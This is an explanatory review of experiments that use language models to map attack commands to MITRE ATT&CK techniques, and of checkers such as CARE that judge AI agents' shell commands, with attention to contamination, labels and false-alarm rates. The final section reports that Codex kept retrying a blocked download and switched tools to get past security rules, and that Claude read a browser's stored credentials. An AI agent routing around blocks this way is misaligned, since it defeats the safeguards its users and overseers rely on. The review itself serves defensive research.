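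This reduction greatly helped the best local model, which could take in only about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the reduced graph, the model found the right technique in 67% of all tests, compared with 16% for the raw logs, which were too long in 57% of cases. With the full graph, it found the technique in 69% of the cases that fitted, but about half of the graphs did not fit, and the model returned nothing for those.

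Finally, the model received the reduced graph, with technique identifiers masked, and instructions to judge the whole sequence of actions. It had to return five techniques in order of confidence, each with a tactic and an explanation. Lupinacci and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt. One had only the instructions, a second added a list of all current technique names and identifiers, and a third added passages from ATT&CK that a search program had selected as relevant, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

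The system assumes that somebody has already detected an attack and knows roughly when it happened. The instructions describe the input as an attack and require five techniques, so the model cannot answer that nothing suspicious took place. The scores therefore measure only how well the model labels techniques.

### The scores

The table gives the HR@5 of two models. gpt-oss-120b was the best of the seven models that Lupinacci and colleagues ran on their own hardware, and Claude Sonnet 5 is an Anthropic model that runs in the cloud. The technique score covers all tests, while the sub-technique score covers only the 214 tests labelled with a sub-technique and requires an exact match.

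| Model and prompt | Technique | Sub-technique |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, instructions only | 60.58% | 33.33% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with the list of names | 64.64% | 43.66% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with retrieved passages | 66.57% | 46.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.91% | 74.76% |

The best local setup found the right technique in 231 of 347 tests and the right sub-technique in 99 of 214. The 95% margin of error on the technique score is about ±5 percentage points. The runner-up, Google's gemma-4-31b, found the technique in only four fewer tests, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. The 24-point gap between the best local setup and Sonnet 5 is far too large to be due to chance.

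The researchers wanted a local model so that victims of a break-in could keep their logs private. They say confidentiality currently requires accepting the gap, which they attribute mainly to the smaller models' limited capacity. But size doesn't fully explain it. With instructions only, a security-trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 49% on techniques, while a general-purpose model with 70 billion scored 35%.

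### Tests that failed but kept their labels

Only 166 of the 347 tests completed, meaning they returned the success code. The other 181 failed, usually because they needed a program that the library does not supply or because the user account lacked the necessary rights. The table shows how the best local setup performed on each group. The reported percentages imply that 111 of the tests with a sub-technique label completed and 103 failed.

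| | Completed tests | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Technique HR@5 | 64.46% | 68.51% |
| Sub-technique HR@5 | 60.36% | 31.07% |

The model did slightly better on the techniques of failed tests, but found their sub-techniques only half as often. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that the early steps of an attack are enough to reveal its general kind, but telling close variants apart requires the complete procedure. All seven local models also did worse on the sub-techniques of failed tests with all three prompts, by 11 points on average.

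The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failure, because the two groups contain different tests. Tests that need unusual programs or administrator rights may also have sub-techniques that are harder to recognise. A cleaner experiment would run each test twice and interrupt one of the runs. The exit code is also only a rough guide to success, because a shell script normally returns the code of its last command. A script can do everything its author intended and still count as failed because a final search found nothing.

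Some of the model's errors on failed tests may be labelling errors, because a failed test keeps its label even if the record contains no evidence for the exact sub-technique. Scoring only completed tests would raise the sub-technique result from 46% to 60%. Agents' commands fail too, so anyone labelling them has to decide whether to label what was attempted or what happened.

### Right name, wrong identifier

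Every model tested sometimes gave the right technique name with another technique's identifier, or the right identifier with the wrong name. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute these mismatches to the models' unreliable memory of the catalogue, so they added its list of names and identifiers to the prompt. The list contains no information about the attack, but adding it raised HR@5 by an average of 6.4 points for techniques and 7.7 points for sub-techniques.

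A score based on identifiers therefore measures both how well a model remembers codes and how well it recognises behaviour. Savchenko's students had a similar difficulty, as they recognised most procedures but often chose the wrong technique. Experimenters can reduce the problem for models by supplying the catalogue, or measure it by scoring names and identifiers separately.

Some mismatches may simply be outdated identifiers, such as T1070.002 for deleting Linux logs, because the experiment used labels from ATT&CK version 19, which was released after every model's training data ended. The list of current names also corrects these identifiers, so the average gains combine two effects that the researchers did not separate.

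### One command and 24 processes

Lupinacci and colleagues launched each test with a single command because an intruder can run a script instead of typing every step. Each command led to an average of 24 process executions. The researchers gave each session one label, which may not fit any of its individual executions.

Copying a test's label onto every execution would produce more than 8,000 labelled examples from 347 tests. As with copying the label onto each of a test's written lines, many labels would be wrong, and a random split would put executions from the same run in both the training and evaluation sets.

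Labelling only the launch command has the opposite problem, because a command such as `bash setup.sh` contains no hint of the technique. A classifier that reads the script in advance can often identify the technique, but not if the script downloads its instructions from the internet while running. Trace2ATT&CK works from a record of what ran, so its scores are little evidence of how well a classifier would do if it had to decide beforehand.

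Trace2ATT&CK follows only the processes that descend from the attacker's shell, so its graph omits any program that the system's scheduler starts later. For a test of scheduled jobs, the graph would contain the command that creates the job but not what the job does.

### Could the models have memorised the tests?

Atomic Red Team is public, so its files may be in the training data of all eight models. A model that has memorised a test could name its technique without analysing the commands. Lupinacci and colleagues give two reasons why this risk may be limited. They masked the identifiers, so no model could copy the answer from the input. They also used labels from version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026 and Atomic Red Team adopted on 2 May. No model's training data went past January, so none could have memorised a label that was new in that version.

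Masking prevents a model from copying the label, but a model trained on the library may still recall the technique, because a test's commands often include an unusual file name or combination of options.

The argument about version 19 applies only to tests whose labels changed, and Lupinacci and colleagues acknowledge that contamination remains possible for the others. Many familiar identifiers did not change, such as T1003.008 for reading the Linux password files. The researchers do not report how many of the 347 tests got new labels or how the models scored on those tests.

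Another of their results suggests that few tests may have been labelled with the new identifiers. Retrieved passages from ATT&CK did not measurably help Sonnet 5, which they take as a sign that the model had already learned this material. But its training data ended three months before MITRE introduced those identifiers. If many tests had used them, the passages should have helped, unless the search program usually failed to find the right ones. It is more likely that most labels were old, so the version argument covers few of the tests.

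Contamination could also explain part of the gap between Sonnet 5 and the local models, since larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. The published scores cannot separate memorisation from skill. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest writing new attack scenarios that no model has seen. An easier first check would be to compare scores on tests with old and new labels, giving the model the current list of identifiers so that it isn't penalised for using outdated ones. Another would be to reword the commands without changing what they do and see whether the score falls.

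### What a hit at five leaves out

HR@5 ignores the order of the five guesses, so Lupinacci and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank. Each test scores 1 if the correct answer is in first place, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on, and 0 if it is missing. The best local setup averages about 0.51 over all tests.

This is enough to estimate how often the first guess was right. Let *p* be the share of tests with the correct technique in first place. The model found the technique somewhere in its list in 66.6% of tests, so the share in places two to five is 0.666 − *p*. Each of those tests adds between 1/5 and 1/2 to the total, which gives

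*p* + (0.666 − *p*)/5 ≤ 0.51 ≤ *p* + (0.666 − *p*)/2

Solving for *p* gives a value between about 35% and 47%. Software that acted only on the first guess would therefore be wrong more than half the time, but an analyst who read all five suggestions would find the library's label among them in two cases out of three.

Top-five scoring can also hide disagreement about the label, as with `nslookup`. Reading `/etc/passwd` fits both account discovery (T1087.001) and dumping Linux password files (T1003.008), and a model that lists both gets the same score whichever it ranks higher.

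HR@5 can also mark correct answers wrong when only one label is accepted. The tests contain up to thirty actions, so a model could list five techniques that all took place and still score zero because the test's author filed it under a sixth. Lupinacci and colleagues acknowledge the single label as a limitation and plan to study longer attacks with several correct techniques.

When a model must give exactly five answers and only one label counts as correct, at least four answers are always wrong, so the experiment can't measure overlabelling. *OntoLogX* (2025), which maps sessions from decoy servers to tactics, lets the model give several tactics but instructs it to include only those it is confident about. That format suits ground truth with several labels per example, where an experimenter can count both missing and unnecessary answers.

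### Experiments with other inputs and labels

Earlier systems used different inputs and sources of labels. The table lists three of them alongside Trace2ATT&CK. Their scores are not comparable because the number of possible answers ranges from seven to roughly 700.

| Source | Input | Source of test labels | Test size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LogPrécis* | Attackers' shell sessions | Experts at the researchers' institutions | 72 sessions in each of 5 random splits | Right tactic for 91% of tokens, and for the whole sequence in 67% of sessions |
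| Deng and colleagues | Single shell commands | The attack library Metta, with outdated labels corrected | Commands from the whole library | Right technique first in 52.4% of cases, in the top five in 83.0% |
| Wudali and colleagues | Detection rules | Splunk | 360 rules | Recall 0.75, precision 0.52 |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | Graphs of processes and commands | Atomic Red Team | 347 tests | Technique in the top five in 67% of cases locally, 91% with Sonnet 5 |

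The experiments from 2023 and 2024 are out of date as measures of what models can do, but they still show how a test's design affects its result. For *LogPrécis*, three experts labelled 360 sessions, mostly from honeypots, which are decoy machines that record what intruders do. Two more experts supervised them and settled conflicts. The researchers trained a small language model on 60% of the sessions, used 20% to choose settings and tested the model on the rest.

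Accuracy was 91% for individual tokens but 67% for sequences of tactics because one wrong token in a long session hardly changes token accuracy but can make the whole sequence wrong. Most tokens were also easy to guess. Discovery accounted for 53% of the words in the labelled sessions, so a program that always answered "discovery" would get about half of them right. Unlike Atomic Red Team, the labelled sessions included a "harmless" class for commands with no attack goal, but it covered only 2.5% of the words.

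SYNAPSE, another honeypot project, includes a classifier that maps attackers' activity to ATT&CK. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, that the classifier had 75% precision and 68% recall on real attack data. They don't say how many sessions were used or where the labels came from, so the figures are hard to judge. They also describe a study in which GPT-4 labelled honeypot logs with techniques at 72% accuracy.

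The commands in honeypot sessions come from real intruders, but most of those intruders are simple automated scripts. Bridges and colleagues call the result a "data desert". In one deployment they cite, scanning scripts produced 99.2% of all activity. Labels for such sessions are therefore a poor guide to how a classifier would handle an agent's longer, more varied work.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the closest earlier experiment to one on single agent commands, in *RACONTEUR*. Their system writes a short description of what a command does, then finds the ATT&CK technique whose official description is most similar. They trained the matching step on Atomic Red Team and tested it on Metta, a separate library of attack tests, to avoid rewarding it for learning patterns specific to one library.

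They also calculated what a program would score if it ignored the command and always guessed the most common techniques in the test set. It would be right 10.7% of the time with one guess and 41.4% with five. Their system's 83.0% is well above that, but GPT-4 reached only 32.5% with five guesses, which is below the baseline. Lupinacci and colleagues report no such baseline for their 347 tests, so it is unclear how close a fixed list of five techniques would come to their 67%.

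RACONTEUR's training and test data were less separate than the names of the two libraries suggest. The system's first step, which writes the descriptions, was trained on several sources, including Metta. A language model had used each command's technique label to help prepare the training answers. Some of the test commands, and hints about their labels, may therefore have reached the system through this step.

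LADE covers more of an analyst's work than the system built by Lupinacci and colleagues, who regard it as the closest design to their own. It reads a long series of commands and scripts, detects whether an attack took place, finds the malicious parts and ranks the techniques. Its test had 35 attack sequences, each with about 990 code snippets. Lupinacci and colleagues compare the sizes of the two tests but not the scores. Comparing the scores would mean little because their system starts with the attack already located.

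Researchers can work from detection rules without running attacks. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could label 360 Splunk rules with techniques, using Splunk's own tags as the correct answers. The system searches the web for the programs and files named in a rule, translates the rule into English, proposes techniques and discards the less convincing ones. With GPT-4-Turbo, it found on average 75% of a rule's tagged techniques, and 52% of the techniques it proposed matched Splunk's tags. Those figures were 46% and 31% when the same model received only the rule and a simple request.

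To limit contamination, Wudali and colleagues used only rules that Splunk had created or modified since November 2024, after the training data of their main models ended. But a rule edited in November may have been public for years with the same label. They collected the rules in December, and Splunk is unlikely to have written 360 new ones in about two months, so many were probably old. The web search could also have leaked labels by returning Splunk's own page about a rule. Background information from the search raised recall from 54% to 75%.

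Splunk's tags can also cause a defensible answer to be scored as wrong. One rule looks for large numbers of locked user accounts, and Splunk labels it *Valid Accounts* (T1078). Wudali and colleagues argue that *Brute Force* (T1110) also applies, because repeated password guessing locks accounts, but the scoring counts that answer as wrong. A parent technique is also counted as wrong if Splunk chose a sub-technique. The precision of 52% therefore partly reflects how complete and specific the tags are. Because the input was a rule, even a perfect score would not show that a model can label the commands the rule detects.

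### Adding cheap labels to expert ones

A few hundred atomic tests are not many for training a classifier. A language model could label thousands of extra commands in a day or two, but a study of a related task gives reason for caution. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) trained a classifier to predict which techniques a software vulnerability makes possible. This task differs from classifying commands because the input is a short English description of the flaw, and the techniques are ones an attacker might use, not ones that somebody carried out.

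The experiment used 1,207 vulnerabilities that MITRE's analysts had labelled by hand, with 121 kept for testing. The trained classifier placed about 67% of the correct techniques in its top five. An untrained method, which ranked techniques by how similar their descriptions were to the vulnerability's, placed 32% there.

Before producing new labels, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy checked how well language models agreed with the analysts. The best local model, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.39, about the same as the classifier it was supposed to improve. An earlier check on 30 vulnerabilities had given 0.47, so relying on that small sample would have overstated the labels' quality.

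They then added the model's labels to the training data and left the test set unchanged. The table gives averages over five training runs with different random starting points. The last column is the average of each technique's F1 score, which is sensitive to rare techniques.

| Training data | Correct techniques in the top five | Average F1 per technique |
|---|---|---|
| 243 expert-labelled examples | 55.6% | 0.114 |
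| 972 expert-labelled examples | 67.3% | 0.177 |
| The same 972, plus 297 labelled by the model | 65.5% | 0.169 |
| The same 972, plus 984 labelled by the model | 65.1% | 0.151 |

The classifier improved with more expert labels and was still improving when they ran out. Doubling the training set with the model's labels did not reliably improve its ranking and made it worse at rare techniques, which were the reason for wanting more data. The extra examples mostly reinforced the common techniques.

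Bonhomme and Dulaunoy reached this conclusion only at the third attempt. In their first comparison, with one training run for each dataset, the new labels appeared to do harm. In the second, with five runs, the labels appeared to give a small but consistent benefit. That benefit disappeared in the third comparison, because the runs without the new labels had scored low by chance in the second.

The cause was that they chose the final version of each classifier by its score on the small test set. Training produced 40 versions and they kept the best, so each reported score was partly due to good luck. Three runs with identical settings gave 63.6%, 68.3% and 68.5%. They corrected this by using separate data to choose the version, and the table shows the results after this correction. Experiments with atomic tests are of a similar size, so a difference of two or three points between classifiers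 may also be due to chance.

The same study also examined labels that come from looking up each vulnerability's general type in a chain of public tables. This method labelled 88% of the vulnerabilities published in 2024, but 53% of the ones it labelled received the same obscure technique, which concerns how Windows searches for programs. The cause is similar to the problem with copying a Sigma rule's tags onto every matching event.

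The result may not carry over to shell commands. A command shows directly what somebody did, so a language model might agree with experts about commands more often than about the possible uses of a flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also tested labels from only one model, and they leave open whether a stronger model or human review would produce labels good enough to help. An experimenter could test this for commands by having experts label a few hundred, measuring how often a model agrees with them, and training a classifier with and without the model's labels.

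## Experiments that separate dangerous commands from ordinary ones

Training or testing a danger detector requires ordinary commands as well as attacks, but none of the three collections contains a sample of ordinary work. AMIDES, a system that learned from Sigma rules, took its ordinary events from one organisation's network. CARE, the checker for agents' shell commands, took its attacks mainly from Atomic Red Team and its safe commands mainly from the public NL2Bash collection.

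### Learning from Sigma rules

AMIDES, the older of the two, runs alongside Sigma rules and tries to catch attacks that evade them. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues presented it in *You Cannot Escape Me* at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, using Sigma rules from 2021. They examined 292 rules about programs starting on Windows. For 129 of them (44%), they found a variant of the attack that did the same thing without triggering the rule.

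AMIDES builds its malicious class from the strings that each rule looks for in a command line, leaving out any that belong to a filter. A rule about the Windows task scheduler might supply little more than the word "create". The benign class consists of command lines from the organisation's own past events. AMIDES splits both kinds of text into words, drops long numbers, and gives rare words more weight. It trains a simple classifier on the result to label a new command line as more like the rules or more like the ordinary events.

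AMIDES also trains a separate classifier for each rule. When the main classifier flags a command, AMIDES uses these classifiers to rank the rules by how well they fit the command, and shows an analyst the top ten. The tags on those rules could then suggest a technique, though some tags are wrong.

Uetz and colleagues tested AMIDES on four weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users, about 155 million program starts. They trained it on the first two weeks and tested it on the other two, using 512 hand-made variants as the attacks. AMIDES caught 358 of the variants (70%) and raised no false alert on more than 74 million ordinary events. It ranked the right rule first for 63% of the variants it caught (about 44% of all 512) and in the top ten for 95% of those it caught.

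AMIDES raised no false alerts because the researchers had set a strict threshold, just above the highest-scoring ordinary event in the training data. With a looser threshold, it could catch 75% of the variants, but only about one alert in ten would be correct, and there would be roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks.

The researchers also trained the same classifier on 461 real commands that trigger the rules, instead of on the rules' text. It did almost equally well, so the rules' text was about as useful for training as the attacks themselves. This is good evidence that Sigma rules can supply the malicious examples for training a classifier to detect dangerous commands, at least for variants of attacks that the rules already describe.

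The benign class is harder to transfer. The events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and a few related programs, such as PDF viewers, and they contained only 266 different program names. A coding agent's work is probably much more varied. Uetz and colleagues checked by hand that the events contained no attacks. Detection fell considerably when they deliberately left 10% to 30% of the variants in the benign training data, so it is risky to treat every unmatched event as benign.

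### Checking an agent's commands before they run

Liu and colleagues built CARE to judge each shell command just before an agent runs it. It gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. They measure how risky the program is, how sensitive the files are, whether the command matches any of 139 known dangerous patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious. CARE combines them as follows:

risk = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

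CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise sends the command to a language model to decide. For example, copying a build folder to another server with `rsync` scores 0.40 for the program and 0.75 for a pattern about transfers between machines. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, so CARE sends the command to the model, which allows it. A static version of CARE works without the language model and blocks every command that scores 0.15 or more.

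The test split has 549 commands. Of the 220 dangerous ones, 137 come from atomic tests, 71 from RedCode-Exec (a benchmark of risky tasks for coding agents), and 12 are well-known attacks that the researchers added. Of the 329 safe ones, 299 come from NL2Bash and 30 are everyday developer commands.

| | Dangerous commands | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 167 | 3 |
| Allowed | 53 | 326 |

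The detection rate is 75.91%, the false-positive rate 0.91% and the F1 score 85.64%. With only three false positives, the true rate for safe commands of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%. The static version caught the same 167 dangerous commands but blocked six safe ones. The language model correctly allowed three of those six, all `rsync` commands, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

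CARE did better than the same language model working alone. When that model classified every command using a prompt that described the main dangers, it caught 67% of the dangerous commands and blocked 11% of the safe ones. In a separate test with 300 harmless shell tasks, CARE blocked one command.

### Results on other attacks

CARE's scores fell on attacks from two other collections, GTFOBins and Exploit-DB. GTFOBins catalogues ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse to get around security restrictions, and Exploit-DB archives public exploits. Liu and colleagues paired the commands from each with an equal number of safe commands from NL2Bash. The table's detection rates for these two collections are derived from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

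| Source of dangerous commands | Number | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test split | 220 | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% |
| GTFOBins | 69 | 59% | 13.04% | 68.91% |
| Exploit-DB | 123 | 54% | 8.13% | 66.33% |

The checkers also ranked differently on Exploit-DB. A list of 22 text patterns had an F1 of 29% on the main split but 82% on Exploit-DB, well above CARE. Liu and colleagues explain that exploits in that archive often contain the same few destructive phrases.

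The rise in false positives is more surprising, because the safe commands still came from NL2Bash. The researchers drew them from a new pool of 547 commands, 170 of which look dangerous but are harmless, such as one that finds and deletes temporary files. This change in selection was enough to raise the false-positive rate about tenfold.

Liu and colleagues also tested commands that an agent had written. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B attack instructions from RedCode-Exec, collected 600 commands from it, and ran each in an isolated container. They measured harm as the share of the 600 that a checker allowed and that then ran successfully. With no checker, 449 commands succeeded (74.83%). CARE reduced this to 315 (52.50%) and the static version to 224 (37.33%). The language model made CARE less safe here, possibly because the same model had written the commands and classified its own phrasing as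 harmless.

The harm measure is useful for comparing checkers on identical agent-style commands, but it doesn't estimate real damage. A command can run successfully and harm nothing. An attempt to upload data to an outside server would count as harmless because the container had no outside network access and the upload would fail. The 600 commands also include no ordinary work, so a checker that blocked everything would get a perfect score. IBM's Granite Guardian had the lowest harm rate, 26.33%, but it also blocked 46% of the safe commands in the main test split. The agent had instructions to attack, so the results don't show how often an agent with an ordinary task does something harmful.

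### Rules and tests from the same catalogue

Of CARE's 139 patterns, 92 come from ATT&CK, the catalogue that Atomic Red Team uses to organise its tests. The patterns can overlap very closely with the test data. In one worked example, a pattern labelled T1485 matches `rm -rf /var/log/*`, which is also in the test split as an atomic test with the same label.

Some overlap is reasonable, since a checker should recognise known attacks. But the score may mostly measure how well two sets of people followed the same catalogue. Liu and colleagues partly check for this by removing groups of patterns from the static version.

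| Static version | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 139 patterns | 167 of 220 (75.91%) | 6 of 329 (1.82%) |
| Without the 92 ATT&CK patterns | 150 of 220 (68.18%) | 1 of 329 (0.30%) |
| Without the 31 GTFOBins patterns | 166 of 220 (75.45%) | 6 of 329 (1.82%) |
| Without the 16 patterns the researchers devised | 152 of 220 (69.09%) | 6 of 329 (1.82%) |

The ATT&CK patterns account for 17 of the 167 detections, so most of CARE's score doesn't depend on them. They also account for five of the six false positives. Whether the added detections justify the added false positives depends on how common dangerous commands are.

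The remaining 150 detections aren't fully independent of the test data either, because CARE's list of risky programs draws on public attack collections and an analysis of errors on benchmarks. The results also don't show how many of the 17 lost detections were atomic tests. If nearly all of them were, the patterns may fit Atomic Red Team better than attacks in general. Repeating the removal separately for atomic tests, RedCode-Exec and Exploit-DB would help settle this.

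### When each class has its own source

Each source in CARE's test split supplies only one class. Every atomic test is dangerous and every NL2Bash command is safe, so a program that could tell the two collections apart would classify all of those commands correctly, even if it used no information about what makes a command dangerous.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues demonstrated this problem with Android apps in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). They trained two detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google Play. One detector's detection rate fell from 96% to 85%, and the other's from 88% to 73%. The detectors had partly learned which store an app came from, and one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address `play.google.com`.

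Shell commands contain similar clues. One atomic test in CARE's test split includes the text `PathToAtomicsFolder/T1546.005`, which reveals both the library and the technique. A classifier trained on the same data would probably learn to use the library's name. CARE is less exposed to this problem because people wrote its patterns and scores, but its language model reads the whole command and may recognise the name.

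In *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, Ongun, Stokes and colleagues (2021) came across such clues in data from Microsoft's security software. Their system used labelled commands to score words, including "aptsimulator" and "attackiq", the names of tools for simulating attacks. These names remained in the malicious class even though the benign class was better matched than CARE's, because it consisted of false alarms from the same product that had detected the attacks.

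Researchers can mask or leave out details that would give a classifier obvious clues to a command's label. *Shell Language Processing* (2021) describes an earlier classifier that also took its benign commands from NL2Bash and its malicious ones from hacking guides. Its developers replaced every domain name and network address with a standard one to keep the classifier from memorising them. Uetz and colleagues gave AMIDES only the command line, because other fields, such as the computer's name, would have revealed whether an event came from the real network or from the laboratory where they made the variants.

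Differences in style remain after masking. AMIDES learned to treat "system32", part of the path to many Windows programs, as a strong sign of a benign command, because full command lines often contain it and rules rarely do. This shortcut lowered the score because the test attacks were also full command lines, and some contained the word. It would have raised the score if the test attacks had been fragments of rules, like the attacks in the training data.

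A direct check is to leave a whole source out of training and then test on it. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Of the 17 datasets, 11 contained only one class, and the classifiers scored lower on datasets they hadn't been trained on. For shell commands, an experimenter could train on RedCode-Exec and NL2Bash, then test on atomic tests and developers' commands. A large drop in score would suggest that the classifier had learned to recognise its sources, though unfamiliar attacks could also lower the score.

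### Finding ordinary commands

NL2Bash comes from question-and-answer forums and cheat sheets for administrators, so its commands are mostly short solutions to problems people asked about. An agent that repairs software also runs test suites, installs packages and writes temporary scripts, but only 30 of the 329 safe commands in CARE's test split were chosen to represent such work. Another checker for shell commands, *aegish*, has a similar design, with 676 malicious commands in categories from GTFOBins and a separate set of 496 harmless ones.

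Sophos (2025) searched for unusual command lines and had a language model label them. The search worked well for finding diverse harmless commands, and adding these to the training data significantly reduced false positives. In later work, Sophos says the usual problem is that benign training data consist mostly of simple, common patterns.

The most relevant source of ordinary commands is the agent's own log, which Anthropic used to measure its classifier's false alarms. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the first of the classifier's two stages wrongly flagged 8.5% of everyday tool calls. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. An experimenter who tested only the two-stage version, using safe commands taken from elsewhere, might not notice this increase in missed actions.

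Somebody still has to check an agent's log before using it as the benign class, because agents sometimes run dangerous commands and the log may contain some that nobody has noticed.

### Is listing users dangerous?

Liu and colleagues label every atomic test in their data as dangerous. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that the library is meant to simulate attacks, and many steps in an attack are harmless by themselves. For example, two of the account discovery tests read `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Linux machine's accounts and which any user can normally read.

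CARE scores such a command as nearly harmless. A program that only reads files scores 0, and reading a file in `/etc` scores 0.10, so the total is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 unless a pattern also matches. At that score, CARE would allow the command. If the test data label the command as dangerous, this sensible decision counts as a miss.

It isn't clear how many such commands the test split contains. The researchers sorted the 220 dangerous commands into seven families, including destructive commands, credential theft and permission changes, but none for gathering information. Tests that list users may be absent or filed under another family. The largest family, "workspace escape", has 80 commands that reach beyond the agent's working folder. It accounts for 30 of CARE's 53 misses, so it would be the first family to check.

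If 20 of the 53 misses turned out to be harmless, relabelling them as safe would raise CARE's detection rate from 76% (167 of 220) to 84% (167 of 200) without any change to the software. A checker that had blocked those 20 commands would lose credit for them.

The right label depends on what the detector is for. On a server where nobody should be logged in, a command that lists users may be the first sign of an intruder, so an analyst would want to know about it. An agent may run the same command to fix a permissions problem, and blocking it would only delay the fix. For supervising agents, an atomic test should count as dangerous only if its command would do harm when run without the user's approval. The other tests can still be used to label techniques.

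### From test scores to alerts

About 40% of the commands in CARE's test split are dangerous. Of the 170 commands CARE blocked, 167 were dangerous, so 98% of its alerts were correct. In real use, dangerous commands are much rarer, so false alarms make up a larger share of alerts. Arp and colleagues use the term "base-rate fallacy" for interpreting a score without accounting for this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends their list of pitfalls to anyone designing an experiment.

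If *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, a million commands include 100 dangerous ones, and CARE blocks about 76 of them. It also blocks 0.91% of the other 999,900, or about 9,100 harmless commands. Only 76 of the roughly 9,200 blocked commands are dangerous, or about 0.8%.

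The table applies the formula to CARE and to two static versions.

| Share of commands that are dangerous | CARE | Static version | Static version without ATT&CK patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (test split) | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| 1% | 46% | 30% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 7.7% | 4.0% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would catch 76 of the dangerous ones, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 ordinary ones.

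The last column shows that the value of the ATT&CK patterns depends on how common dangerous commands are. On the test split, the patterns raise the static version's F1 from 81% to 85%. But if 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, then in a million commands they catch about 8 more dangerous ones and wrongly block about 15,000 more harmless ones. This estimate rests on only five safe commands in the test split, so the true numbers could be very different.

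These calculations assume that both error rates stay the same outside the test, which is doubtful. If CARE performed as it did on Exploit-DB, about one alert in 1,500 would be correct. If its false-positive rate were instead 0.33%, as in the 300 harmless tasks, about one in 50 would be.

Experiments with a different kind of detector also suggest caution. Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 programs that look for malicious instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. One wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30% of harmless tool outputs in one simulated agent environment and 67% in another. Detectors that raised many false alarms in one environment usually did so in the other, but their ability to catch attacks was less consistent. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, one detector caught 72% of the attacks in the first environment and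 15% in the second.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. If an agent runs 100 harmless commands and each has an independent 0.91% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9909¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. Commands in a session often resemble each other, so the false alarms would probably cluster in fewer sessions.

If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, CARE's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 13,000 harmless commands, for half of its alerts to be correct. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an experimenter would have to run CARE on about 40,000 varied harmless commands without a false alarm, but its test split has 329.

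## Observations of the commands AI agents run

A test set of collected commands gives only indirect evidence of how detection rules treat AI agents at work. Two security companies have published more direct evidence from computers they monitor.

### Rules that agents triggered on Windows

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, covers seven days in June on Windows machines that ran coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. It counts rules that fired on programs an agent started, directly or through other programs, and groups the rules mostly by ATT&CK tactic. Some rules block an action, while others only record it.

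| | Blocking rules | Silent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group | Credential access, 56.2% | Evasion, 38.5% |
| Second | Execution, 28.8% | Command and control, 34.0% |
| Third | "Disrupt", 4.1% | Execution, 11.1% |

"Disrupt" is Sophos's own category. Here it consisted of attempts to run little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious.

The percentages count machines, so a rule that fired fifty times on one machine counts once. The 56.2% figure is neither the share of agents' commands that touched credentials nor the share of machines with such a hit. The analysis gives no totals. The three percentages for blocking rules fit a total as small as 73 (41, 21 and 3, with 8 in other groups), but they also fit larger totals. If the total is that small, one popular add-on could noticeably change the percentages.

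One rule, which detects programs decrypting credentials saved in a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access hits. Sophos gives the example of GStack, a set of extra skills for agents, but doesn't say how many of the hits came from it. GStack's browsing skill used PowerShell to decrypt browser data so that Claude Code could operate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the detection was justified.

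In another case, Claude closed a browser's processes and ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also ran `cmdkey.exe /list`, the credential-listing command from the eighth atomic test for T1087.001. Atomic Red Team labels that test as account discovery, but Sophos discusses the command under credential access. A classifier trained on the Atomic Red Team label would therefore recognise the command but categorise it poorly.

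Codex provided the clearest example of persistence. To download a Python installer from python.org, it first tried `certutil.exe`, a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files, but a rule blocked it. Codex tried again a second later with a different output path, and ten minutes later it tried several more variations. Three seconds after those, it switched to `bitsadmin.exe`, another built-in program that can download files, and a different rule blocked that. Human intruders also change tools when a defence stops them, so this pattern used to be a useful sign of an attacker.

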